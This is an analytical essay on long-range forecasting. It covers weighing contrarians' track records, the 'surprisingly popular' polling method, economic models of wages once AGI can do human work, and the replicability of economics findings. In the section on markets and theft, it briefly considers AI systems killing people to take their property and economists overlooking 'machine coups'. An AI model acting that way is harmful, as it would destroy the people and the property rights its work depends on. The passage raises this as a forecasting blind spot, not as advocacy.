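In a hypothetical group of 1,000 contrarians who make one claim each, 100 are reliable and 900 are not. If 60 of the reliable contrarians and 45 of the others are right, 105 of the 1,000 claims are true. A claim from a contrarian with no track record therefore has a 10.5% chance of being true.

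Now suppose that evidence confirms one person's claim. That person is one of the 105, and 60 of those are reliable, so the chance that this person is reliable rises from 10% to 57%. The chance that their next claim is true becomes

0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation works for longer records.

| Record so far | Chance that the person is reliable | Chance that the next claim is true |
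|---|---|---|
| One failure | 4% | 7% |
| None | 10% | 10.5% |
| One success and one failure | 36% | 25% |
| One success | 57% | 36% |
| Two successes | 94% | 57% |

One success more than triples the chance that the next claim is true. That claim is still more likely to be false, so the sensible response is usually to investigate it, as Yudkowsky would with cold fusion.

The 36% figure assumes that a person who is reliable about archaeology is also reliable about economics. If reliability in one subject is unrelated to reliability in another, the chance stays at 10.5%. If reliability carries over half the time, the chance is about 23%. The case for pooling therefore depends on the empirical question of how far reliability carries over between fields.

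The result also depends on how good the best contrarians are. If the reliable ones are right about only 30% of their contrarian claims, one success raises the chance that a person's next claim is right to just 15%. Even someone known to be reliable would be wrong about most of their contrarian claims.

Forecasters must also count failures, which are easy to forget. In 2009 Yudkowsky praised several critics who had accused a field of ignoring its own evidence, among them Hanson on medical spending and the science writer Gary Taubes on diet. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he cited his support for Taubes's theory of obesity as an example of a contrarian claim on which he had been badly wrong. A fair record of Yudkowsky's contrarian judgments would have to include that error.

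Pooling judgments uses people's records to adjust the estimate for a single claim. When a scenario needs several contrarian claims to be true, their chances still multiply. If two people with one success each make unrelated claims, each claim has a 36% chance of being true, and the chance that both are true is 13%. If one person with one success makes both claims, the chance is 21%, because a reliable person is likely to be right about both. Trust in a person makes a scenario built from that person's claims somewhat more plausible, but each additional claim still lowers the scenario's probability.

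### Agreement within a subculture

People who share one contrarian view often share others because they talk to each other. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether Hanson was a contrarian or a conformist, since libertarian views were unusual among economists but, the reader believed, common in Hanson's department. Yudkowsky agreed that if nearly all contrarian views were local conformity, there would be no general tendency to be contrarian, only unrelated ideologies. Hanson suggested that the pollster also ask respondents whom they know and recruit pairs of acquaintances, to estimate how much people's answers resemble their friends'.

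The effect on a forecast can be very large. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. So *n* people with correlated errors are worth only as much as

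*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent people. For ten people and a correlation of 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Asking more members of the same group hardly helps, since even a thousand of them are worth only 1.25. Two groups of ten whose errors have nothing to do with each other are worth about 2.4. A forecaster who has heard from ten members of a subculture should therefore look for someone outside it before asking an eleventh.

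In the LessWrong post *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, Gram_Stone (2016) proposes looking for people who could not have copied their beliefs from those around them. The post was about recruiting such people to the forum, but the idea also suits a poll. Gram_Stone found an Amazon book reviewer through a book on unusual gardening methods and was surprised by the reviewer's other opinions. The reviewer thought that people overestimate the risks of nuclear power, took evolutionary psychology seriously and had written about such subjects for more than ten years.

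Gram_Stone emailed the reviewer about a whole community of similar people. The reviewer replied that, on a friend's recommendation, they had already bought a collection of Yudkowsky's essays and started reading it. The reviewer may have formed their opinions long before that, but an outsider would have trouble telling. Gram_Stone also called the reviewer's opinions correct because Gram_Stone shared them, and the test questions have the same problem.

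### When experts can stay wrong

Someone who wants to use contrarian judgments also has to decide which experts to doubt. *Inadequate Equilibria* uses economic theory to make that choice. Yudkowsky begins with an old joke about an economist who will not pick up a $20 bill because, if it were real, someone would have taken it already. This reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but a bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down.

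Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to expert opinion. Thousands of well-paid people try to predict the relative prices of large companies' shares over the next few months. They soon learn whether they were right, and anyone who spots an error can make money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. He therefore doesn't expect to beat the market, and thinks nobody should believe a relative who claims to.

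He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost output by creating too little money. Only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. An outsider who sees the mistake can't correct it, and can't profit from it either, because share prices already reflect the bad policy. So a mistake can last for years even if many people know about it. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly thinks disagreement with an institution is most reasonable where insiders may know that the critic is right but have trouble acting on it.

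Yudkowsky took his criticism of the Bank of Japan from economists who wrote blogs, such as Scott Sumner. He believed them partly because he had seen some of them make correct predictions before. This was an informal kind of pooling, although the earlier predictions did not have to come from a different subject. In 2013 the bank's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began a programme meant to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, Japan's real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%.

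Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also did not stay near the bank's 2% target until at least 2022. Barnett does not conclude that printing money was a mistake, and he does not strongly disagree with Sumner's general views.

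A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that, since inflation stayed so low, the bank never delivered the policy he wanted, but that would leave his forecast untested, so it couldn't count as a success. It is also doubtful that the forecast was contrarian. Yudkowsky reports that Nobel laureates had criticized the bank's policy, that Ben Bernanke had written about its errors before he headed the US Federal Reserve, and that Japanese governments had pressed the bank to change course. He calls the example cherry-picked. It shows an outsider siding with prominent economists against an institution, which is easier than being right when most of a profession disagrees.

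The incentives argument applies to long-range forecasts because, as Beckstead pointed out, accurate ones earn almost no reward today. A mistaken consensus could therefore survive. But contrarians have equally weak incentives to be accurate. Weak incentives are a reason to trust the consensus less, though they don't show whether it is too high or too low.

Forecasters can also claim without evidence that experts have weak incentives to be right whenever they dislike the experts' conclusion. Yudkowsky warns about this later in the book, in *Living in an Inadequate World*, where he says a careless reader could dismiss physicists' findings on the Higgs boson because physicists belong to a broken academic system. Anyone who finds such failures everywhere learns nothing by looking for them.

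### Which contrarians get heard

A forecaster who finds contrarians by reading will mostly find the entertaining ones. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, a blog post republished on LessWrong, argues that ideas spread on blogs for reasons unrelated to their truth. Many people enjoy reading that education or medicine is useless, but few will read a long literature review concluding that schools do roughly what everyone thought. Austrian economics, a school outside the mainstream, has many blogs devoted to it, while hardly anybody writes a blog against it.

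The post's author used to take such claims seriously, and six months earlier would have bet at two to one that the COVID virus escaped from a laboratory. After reading the opposing case in detail, the author thought this far less likely than an animal origin. The author also turned against Caplan's claims about education and mental illness, and would now bet at nine to one against Hanson's claim that medical care does little for health. In each case the author had pictured the mainstream side as dull officials, but found very able people who had studied the subject longer than the contrarian had.

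This is one reader's experience with a handful of controversies, and several of the verdicts are disputed. Other readers objected that the post relied on a critic who had misdescribed Hanson's position on medicine. The explanation still seems right, because it doesn't depend on who is right in each controversy. If readers reward surprise, the contrarian claims that reach a forecaster will be a poor sample of all contrarian claims. *Disciplined iconoclasm* (2025), a post about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, makes a related point by citing Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

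One reply to *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* was that correct contrarians stop being seen as contrarian. If they are articulate, they persuade people, and their claim becomes the ordinary view. For instance, many people now accept that small psychology studies are often unreliable, so this no longer seems contrarian. Judging contrarians only by claims that are still contrarian today therefore leaves out their successes. Alexander's method avoids this by scoring old disagreements that evidence has since settled.

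Another reader said that contrarians in this community had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID, and that these successes outweighed many errors. Like Hanson's defence of contrarian ventures, this is a better argument for investors than for forecasters. Someone else replied that contrarianism had nothing to do with those successes, and nobody produced a full list of hits and misses that could settle the disagreement.

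### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can identify a correct minority without test questions or personal track records. The pollster asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The method, which they call "surprisingly popular", then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

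One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of respondents say yes and expect 85% of people to agree with them. The other 40% say no, but many of them know that the question is a trap, and on average they expect 65% to say yes. The average prediction is therefore

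0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 65% = 77%.

Only 60% actually said yes, so "no" received 40% of the votes when people had predicted 23%. The method chooses "no", the minority answer.

Suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania if it were, and 60% would say so if it were not. People who are unsure will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% will say it is, which is below the average prediction. The true answer gets more votes than people expect because their predictions give some weight to the possibility that it is false.

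This reasoning assumes that respondents agree about how people would vote in each case and draw sensible conclusions from what they know. If they don't, the method can select a conspiracy theory. Suppose 10% of people believe one and expect 20% of others to agree, while everyone else expects only 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 6.5%, below the actual 10%, so the theory counts as surprisingly popular.

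The method also needs some respondents to know something relevant. Nobody knows what wages will be in 2060, so it cannot find that answer, but a pollster could use it on a narrower question that experts can judge. Suppose a pollster asked growth economists about Hanson's use of their models, and on average they expected 95% to reject it, much as Caplan did. If only 80% rejected it, the 20% siding with Hanson would be four times the share the economists expected, and the method would choose his answer.

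## The case for keeping economic theory but not its historical regularities

A survey of growth economists would show what they think of Hanson's forecast, but not whether their instincts, which come from studying economies run by people, apply to an economy run by machines. Another group of forecasters thinks that economic reasoning still applies but these instincts don't, so they keep the arguments about incentives, prices and costs and drop the patterns that economists have learned from technologies such as looms, tractors and computers.

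Byrnes set out this view for a general audience in August 2025. He thinks that people who have seen films about robots ask sensible questions about AGI, such as what it will want, but that economics courses teach them to stop asking. He blames four habits: dividing inputs into labour and capital, expecting markets to reach equilibrium, measuring change by GDP, and considering trade but not theft.

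### Labour, capital and software

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, meaning people's work, and capital, meaning equipment such as machines and buildings. Byrnes objects that both words carry unspoken assumptions. AGI as he defines it would start companies, do research and learn new skills, as labour does. But because AGI isn't human, an economist will tend to class it as capital and expect it to make its operators more productive, as an injection-moulding machine does.

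Whether machines count as capital or labour changes the forecast. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard model of production, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Doubling the capital stock therefore raises output by 26%, while doubling the labour supply raises it by 59%. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) counts AGI as labour. It assumes that there are 100 million machine workers at first, about the number of advanced AI chips it expects in 2030, and that their number doubles every year. It estimates that GDP would grow by only a third each year before capital catches up, which is too low for the two-thirds labour share it uses.

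The economist Jakub Growiec, who replied to Byrnes and largely agreed with him, would instead divide inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether people or machines supply them. A dockworker's muscles and a crane are both hardware, while the dockworker's judgment and a program that schedules the ships are both software. AGI fits this scheme easily, since its robots are hardware and its thinking is software. In a comment on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Growiec says he came to this framework while trying not to write irrelevant or misleading papers.

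His division between hardware and software also suggests why past automation could be a misleading guide to AGI. Engines and machine tools added much hardware, but people still supplied most of the software. Human thinking became relatively scarce, so employers paid more for it. AGI would add software too, which would end that scarcity.

Other readers thought economists already had the concepts they needed. One proposed treating AGI as human capital (people's skills and training). Another pointed out that Tyler Cowen, one of the economists Byrnes criticises, had written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly an increase in capital and partly a rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), which shows that Cowen had noticed the problem.

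### Markets, GDP and theft

Byrnes also thinks economists are too quick to assume that a market will settle at a stable price. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, he argues that manufacturers make more AGI when its price is high, and that AGI finds more projects worth doing when its price is low. Each response sets off the other, and he sees no point at which the process stops. He cites humanity's growth from a few thousand individuals to eight billion as a precedent. He also mentions cyanobacteria, which can double in a day, as evidence that a self-copying factory is physically possible.

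Byrnes goes too far when he says that AGI makes equilibrium impossible. One reader replied that a price can balance supply and demand today even if both will be larger tomorrow, and that economists study growing economies all the time. In Korinek and Suh's model (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024), for example, capital, output and consumption all settle at the same constant growth rate once machines can do every task. Byrnes's argument is better taken as a warning that the quantity of AGI may not level off.

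The same reader expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow the process, and mentioned growing management costs as a possible further limit, without claiming they were likely. Byrnes replied that an overgrown company would lose business to smaller rivals. He added that human brains run on sugar, water and oxygen, so human-level computing doesn't need rare materials. This is a good answer about the eventual limits, but it is weaker for the first decade or so because the power stations would still have to be built.

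Byrnes's complaint about GDP is that the world could change beyond recognition while measured growth stayed modest. As the economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate its growth by averaging the growth of different products, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose that machine thinking gets so cheap that it accounts for only 1% of spending. If its output doubles in a year while everything else grows by 1%, real GDP grows by

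0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 2%.

GDP growth can look ordinary in a year when one product grows rapidly, if the other 99% of spending grows by only 1%. One objection is that a technology able to transform the world would transform many industries, and GDP growth would then rise. This is true, because the other 99% of spending would then grow faster than 1%. Forecasters should therefore say which products they expect to grow, rather than treat GDP as a measure of everything.

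Byrnes considers his last point the most important. Economics students learn that two parties do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but they may forget that the stronger party can sometimes do better still by killing the other and taking its property. Economic theory can deal with this, because theft is also a response to incentives, but the usual results about trade and all the wage forecasts below assume that someone enforces property rights. One reader said economists leave out machine coups because they don't expect AI to have the ability or the inclination to attempt one. If so, they are relying on a judgment about AI, a subject in which they have no special expertise.

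The commenter who said that most economists doubt superintelligence will arrive within a decade thought that this doubt was the real dispute and that Byrnes had misidentified it. The commenter also called the post uncharitable to the economists who now study transformative AI, and mentioned a summer course for graduate students at Stanford. Restrepo wrote his chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume on transformative AI, and *What will remain for people to do* describes a growing formal literature.

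Byrnes answered that ten years was not the issue. People plan for the climate of 2100, he argued, so anyone who expected superintelligence within fifty years would already treat it as central to their view of the future. He objects to economists who find the effects of AGI so implausible that they never consider whether it is possible, not to those who say it would have extreme effects but will not arrive soon.

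Two economists in the comments recognised their colleagues in this description. Their agreement is some evidence that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't show that economics courses cause it. Byrnes says that computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes. Testing his claim would require comparing economists with people who have as much education in another subject.

### Comparative advantage with cheap machines

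Comparative advantage, the principle behind gains from trade, is a common reason for thinking that people will always have well-paid work, since they would do the tasks at which machines outperform them least.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 10 meals. The machine is 100 times as fast at writing reports but only twice as fast at cooking.

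*What will remain for people to do* takes from economic theory the insight that machines won't necessarily do every task, even if they are better at all of them. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals an hour, while a person can cook 10 meals an hour. If a report sells for $10 and customers pay $4 to have a meal cooked, the machine earns $1,000 an hour from reports but would earn only $80 from cooking. If there are few machines, their owners will use them all for reports, and the person will earn $40 an hour by cooking. No machine will compete until the price of cooking reaches $50 a meal.

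Suppose anyone can run another machine for $1 an hour. Companies add machines until another hour of machine work brings in $1, whichever job the machine does.

| | Few machines | Machines copied at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's earnings per hour | $1,000 | $1 |
| Price of a report | $10 | 1 cent |
| Price of cooking a meal | $4 | 5 cents |
| A person's hourly wage for cooking | $40 | 50 cents |

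The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and would earn only a cent an hour from reports. But comparative advantage determines which job the person does, and the cost of a machine determines the pay. If a person produces *h* units an hour at some task, a machine produces *m*, and a machine-hour costs *c*, the wage is

*w* = *c* × *h*/*m*

for the task where *h*/*m* is highest. Here that is $1 × 10/20.

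Trade between countries works the same way if one of them is large enough, as Restrepo points out. In David Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. The other may make both goods if it is very large, and its costs then set their relative price. Machines would be in the position of the large country. If they left an essential task to people, its output would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy.

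Restrepo's rule ties the wage to the computing that a worker saves, so the wage is sensitive to how much computing a brain's work requires. At an invented price of $1 for 10²⁰ operations, a job that needs 10¹⁶ operations a second uses 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations an hour and pays 36 cents an hour. If the job needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, it pays $36 an hour. Both rates of computing lie within the range of estimates for the human brain that Restrepo cites, so economic theory alone cannot determine whether the wage would be enough to live on.

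Other prices matter too. In the example, 50 cents pays for cooking ten meals, which is what the person cooks in an hour. But suppose ingredients cost $2 a meal both when machines are scarce and when they are plentiful, because machine owners compete for the farmland in the second case. With an hour's pay, the person can then buy a quarter of a meal when machines are plentiful, compared with more than six meals when they were scarce.

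### New tasks and who does them

There is good evidence that the quantity of work is not fixed, but this does not guarantee that there will be work for humans. A reader of *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* imagined an economy with a hundred AIs for every person and an unemployment rate of 1%. Every human could be out of work, since people would make up just under 1% of the workforce.

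A forecaster who expects new work to create human jobs has to assume that people will do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines, at least for a while. Even if new work appears at a constant rate, the amount left to people depends heavily on how long that advantage lasts. Suppose that 100 new kinds of task appear each year. People would have about 2,000 kinds of new task to themselves at any time if machines took 20 years to learn each one, but only about eight if machines took a month.

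In the past, machines took over new tasks slowly because engineers had to design a different machine for each job. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all tasks, including any that appear later. By that definition, AGI could do a new task as soon as it appeared. A critic who still expects new tasks to keep wages up is disputing that anyone will build AGI, or that it would be cheap enough to use.

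Korinek and Suh give a reason to expect a short delay. They treat every job as a combination of very small tasks that use basic brain functions, and argue that new jobs only recombine these tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what result is wanted, writing a draft, reading the output and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed, so a machine that can do all such tasks should also be able to do the next new job.

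But Korinek and Suh assume an unchanging set of small tasks, and their model does not test that assumption. A machine might manage every step of running a company and still fail to keep one going for years, because combining the steps is itself difficult. People could then keep new jobs for longer than the argument suggests.

Humans might keep some jobs because customers or voters want a human to do them. One of Byrnes's readers mentioned jurors, notaries and entertainers, and noted that people still play in chess tournaments although computers are unbeatable. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Byrnes accepts that these jobs may exist but asks where the customers get their money. If people earn money only by serving each other and spend some of it on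 goods from machines, they will run out. They also need income from property, charity or the state, and with that income they could manage without the jobs.

### Models in which wages rise and then fall

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. Full automation should raise output and shrink labour's share, so wages could rise or fall. If output per worker grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 3%, the average wage halves. If the share falls only to 12%, the average wage doubles. Several recent models describe when each effect is stronger.

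Korinek and Suh assume that production requires many different tasks, and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. People can do all of the tasks, machines can do some of them, and one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. Automation raises wages at first because machines do more of the tasks that complement people's work. But it also crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers the value of each extra worker. Eventually this second effect outweighs the first, and wages fall.

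In one example, each worker has ten units of capital and the tasks are very hard to substitute for each other. If the wage is 1 when machines do none of the tasks, the formula gives a wage of about 2.4 when machines can do half of them and about 6.8 when they can do 82%. The wage then falls back to 1 by the time machines can do 91%. Output keeps growing during the fall and ends at eleven times its starting level. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first 80% of automation would expect wages to keep rising, just before most of the gain disappeared.

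Labour stays scarce, and so earns more than capital, only while

*K*/*L* > *s*/(1 − *s*).

Preventing a collapse in wages requires more than nine units of capital per worker when machines can do 90% of tasks, and more than 99 when they can do 99%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If the hardest tasks are automated slowly enough, it does, and wages may rise forever. If machines can do every task, no amount of capital is enough and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after five, and wages collapse in both cases. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones, and wages fall, then recover as capital accumulates.

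This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's result that workers as a group end up better off, because he compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's example, the final wage equals the wage before any automation, so workers lose only what they had gained since. People today have already had some of those gains, so the comparison with a world without computers should not reassure them much.

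The path to the final wage also depends on what limits automation. If the supply of computing is the limit, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly, though pay for a particular skill can fall temporarily while machines take over some of the tasks that use it. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, companies with spare computing adopt each new method immediately, and wages jump up or down. Workers can earn a large premium while their skill is the only way to do something essential, but they lose it as soon as machines can do the last of their tasks.

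Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, assume less automation in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, much as Growiec does. In their model, AI can take over all the work that people could do remotely, but workers can move into physical jobs. In their main simulation, with fixed amounts of AI and equipment, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads and displaced workers crowd into physical work.

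The fall in wages disappears if AI capital doubles every six months. Wages then rise throughout and level off some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence work, because intelligence and physical production depend on each other, and once AI is abundant, more of it adds almost nothing. If AI could easily replace physical goods and services, wages would do worse in the late stages of automation but could grow without limit afterwards. Kording doubts that it could, saying in Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work, wages, jobs* that "we kind of need actual stuff".

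This model does not address Byrnes's scenario, in which AGI includes robots that can do the physical jobs too. It also relies on past data. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure for how easily capital replaced labour in American factories. That figure is 0.6, and anything below 1 means that production requires both inputs. They acknowledge borrowing it and test other values, but wages level off in the model only if it stays below 1. Forecasters who keep the theory but drop the historical regularities may still need a regularity to supply the numbers.

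### When a pattern depends on its conditions

Economists themselves warn against extending past patterns too far. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relation observed in past data can fail when a government tries to use it, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The usual example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the Phillips curve. In British data from 1861 to 1957, wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the relation depended on people expecting fairly stable prices. Once they expected inflation, they demanded higher pay to match it, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

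The same reasoning applies to automation and wages. Wages rose alongside machinery for two centuries, but during that time machines could do only some tasks and people had to do the rest. If wages kept rising because people were still needed, the pattern gives no reason to expect high wages once people are no longer needed. Epoch AI similarly argues that AGI may defy historical precedent.

Lucas proposed building models from things that a policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This is harder to do here, since AGI would change the technology. A forecaster can still rely on companies seeking profit, but has to guess what the machines will cost and what they will need.

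The objection is that people have often wrongly announced the end of this pattern. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, but unemployment fell over the next five years. *What will remain for people to do* quotes eminent researchers who wrote in 2017 that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction.

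A claim that a historical pattern has broken can still be more likely wrong than right, even after a forecaster finds that a condition the pattern depended on has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in 20 such claims is right, and that forecasters who check find a changed condition in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false alarms. A claim that passes this check has odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of being right, up from 5%.

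The failure of past warnings about automation counts against some forecasts about AGI but not others. A forecast that machines will soon do all human work is the kind that failed in 1964, and that poor record should be the starting point for judging it. A forecast of what would happen to wages if machines could cheaply do all human work is conditional. The old warnings do not count against it, because machines in the 1960s could not do most jobs and so the condition was never met. It was met for horses once engines could do nearly all the work that people kept them for, and demand for working horses never recovered. The comparison with people is limited, however, because people can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines.

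## How reliable economic findings are over long horizons

Forecasters who distrust historical patterns still rely on published economic findings, as Kording and Marinescu did when they used a figure from American factories. Such a forecast can be no more reliable than the finding it depends on. Economists may agree on the finding less than the forecaster assumes, or the studies behind it may be wrong. Even a correct finding may be of little help in forecasting fifty years ahead.

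### How far economists agree

Much of the evidence on how far economists agree comes from a panel of about forty economists from seven leading departments, which the University of Chicago's business school set up in 2011. The school regularly sends them a statement about a current economic question, and they agree, disagree or say they are uncertain. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the answers to the first 80 questions. Only 6% of the answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody opposed it.

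This measure is generous because it doesn't count uncertainty as disagreement. For example, 54% of respondents disagreed that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise GDP growth by at least 1% in 2012, 41% were uncertain and nobody agreed. Gordon and Dahl count this as a consensus. When they treated "uncertain" as a separate answer, 30% of responses differed from the most common answer.

The panel agreed most where economists had done the most research. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers than questions with none, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus. The widest split was over whether cheap gas from fracking would greatly increase American exports, a subject with little research and no obvious party line. Gordon and Dahl also found no sign of rival camps in which some members would always give the free-market answer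 and others the opposite.

Later results are similar. A blogger, pstblog (2016), found that roughly 90% of about 7,000 votes from the same panel were within 1.5 points of the consensus on a five-point scale. When the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, helped put one of the panel's questions to senior economists in New Zealand, 88% favoured admitting more highly educated migrants.

Caplan's post *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* raises the possibility that shared politics explains some of the Chicago panel's agreement. Nobody has published the members' political views, but they seem to lean heavily Democratic, and Caplan thinks most economists choose a party before they study economics. The search for opposing camps within the panel can't rule out a shared political influence, because it compares the members only with each other.

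Most economists have done little research on an economy where machines do all the work, so the fracking question is probably a better guide than the average question to how much they would agree about such an economy.

### How well published results hold up

Many studies can agree on a finding and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 experiments that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting each original effect. Eleven of the experiments, or 61%, again gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. Effects in the repeat experiments averaged about two-thirds of their original size.

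Long-range forecasters are much more likely to rely on estimates from real economies, such as how much a tax changes employment, than on laboratory experiments. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) collected about 64,000 such estimates from more than 6,700 studies on 159 topics. The median statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists, was 18% or less, while researchers usually aim for 80%. The paper concluded that nearly 80% of the reported effects were too large, typically by a factor of two.

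When researchers mainly publish significant results, low power leads to published estimates that exaggerate the true effect. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error. In a study with 18% power, the true effect is about 1.04 standard errors, so an estimate in the right direction is significant only if it is at least 1.96/1.04, or nearly 1.9, times the true effect.

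The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, is an important example for forecasts about automation. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) found that published estimates averaged 0.9. After correcting for selective publication and weaknesses in method, they put the figure at 0.3. Kording and Marinescu's 0.6 is between the two. All three figures are below 1, so they support the assumption that production needs both inputs, but how strongly it needs both depends on which figure is right.

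In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Abel Brodeur and colleagues reran the analyses of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They could fully reproduce more than 85% of the results from the original data and code, though they found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. They then made more than 5,500 reasonable changes to the analyses, such as using a different sample, and about 70% of the results held up.

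Miloš Fišar and colleagues (*Reproducibility in Management Science*, 2024) organised more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 articles from one business journal. Among articles published after the journal began to require data and code, the reviewers could fully or largely reproduce over 95% of those for which they had everything they needed. The share was 68% including articles whose data or software they couldn't obtain.

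These results are fairly good, so careless arithmetic is unlikely to be a reason to reject a well-known finding. But rerunning an analysis on the same data can't show whether the relation holds in another country or century.

### How far ahead the past can guide a forecast

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested how well simple statistical methods would have predicted the past. They used 136 series, each covering about 150 years, on subjects such as growth, inflation and interest rates in rich countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they forecast the average over the following 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and did it again. Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time.

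The simplest method assumes that each year is independent of the last. If yearly values have a standard deviation of σ, and a forecaster uses *T* years of data to predict the average over *h* years, the standard error of the forecast is

σ × √(1/*h* + 1/*T*).

Suppose σ is 4 percentage points and *T* is 48. On the assumption that good and bad years cancel out, the standard error is 1.4 points for a ten-year average but 0.8 points for a fifty-year average. A forecaster who uses this method will therefore be more confident about the average over the next fifty years than over the next ten.

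The method's ranges were too narrow for variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth, inflation and share returns. They typically contained the outcome 50% of the time over ten years and 27% over fifty. Good and bad years often come in long runs, so they cancel out less than the method assumes.

Methods that allow for such runs did better. Over 25 years, the ranges from the best two typically contained the outcome 66% or 67% of the time, almost exactly the intended rate. Over 50 years, the best method's ranges typically contained the outcome 58% of the time, but the figure was below 32% for a quarter of the series and above 81% for another quarter. Lunsford and West conclude that no method was reliable over 50 years. The test at that horizon is also weak because their data contain only two non-overlapping 50-year periods.

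Some variables are harder to forecast than others. In a 2021 version of their paper, Lunsford and West compared their forecasts with the US Social Security Administration's projections for the next 25 years. The growth forecasts were roughly similar, but for long-term interest rates, the agency's central projection was distinctly higher and its range was narrower.

### Growth to 2100

Forecasters often assume that 2% annual growth will continue to the end of the century. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated how wrong this assumption might be by surveying experts and applying a statistical method designed for long-run trends. Their main estimate is that world income per person will grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both methods showed much more uncertainty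 than studies of climate change had assumed.

If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 1.0% and 3.2%. Because growth compounds, differences within this range lead to large differences in income over long periods. After 80 years at a yearly rate of *g*, income is (1 + *g*)⁸⁰ times its starting level.

| Yearly growth | Income after 80 years, as a multiple | Starting from $20,000 |
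|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.2 | $44,000 |
| 2.0% | 4.9 | $98,000 |
| 2.1% | 5.3 | $105,000 |
| 3.2% | 12.4 | $249,000 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth changes final income by about 8%. The highest growth rate in the range produces more than five times the income of the lowest. The gap widens over longer periods. Newell, Pizer and Prest calculate that income per person in 2200 would be $150,000 if growth were 1% a year and $5 million if it were 3%.

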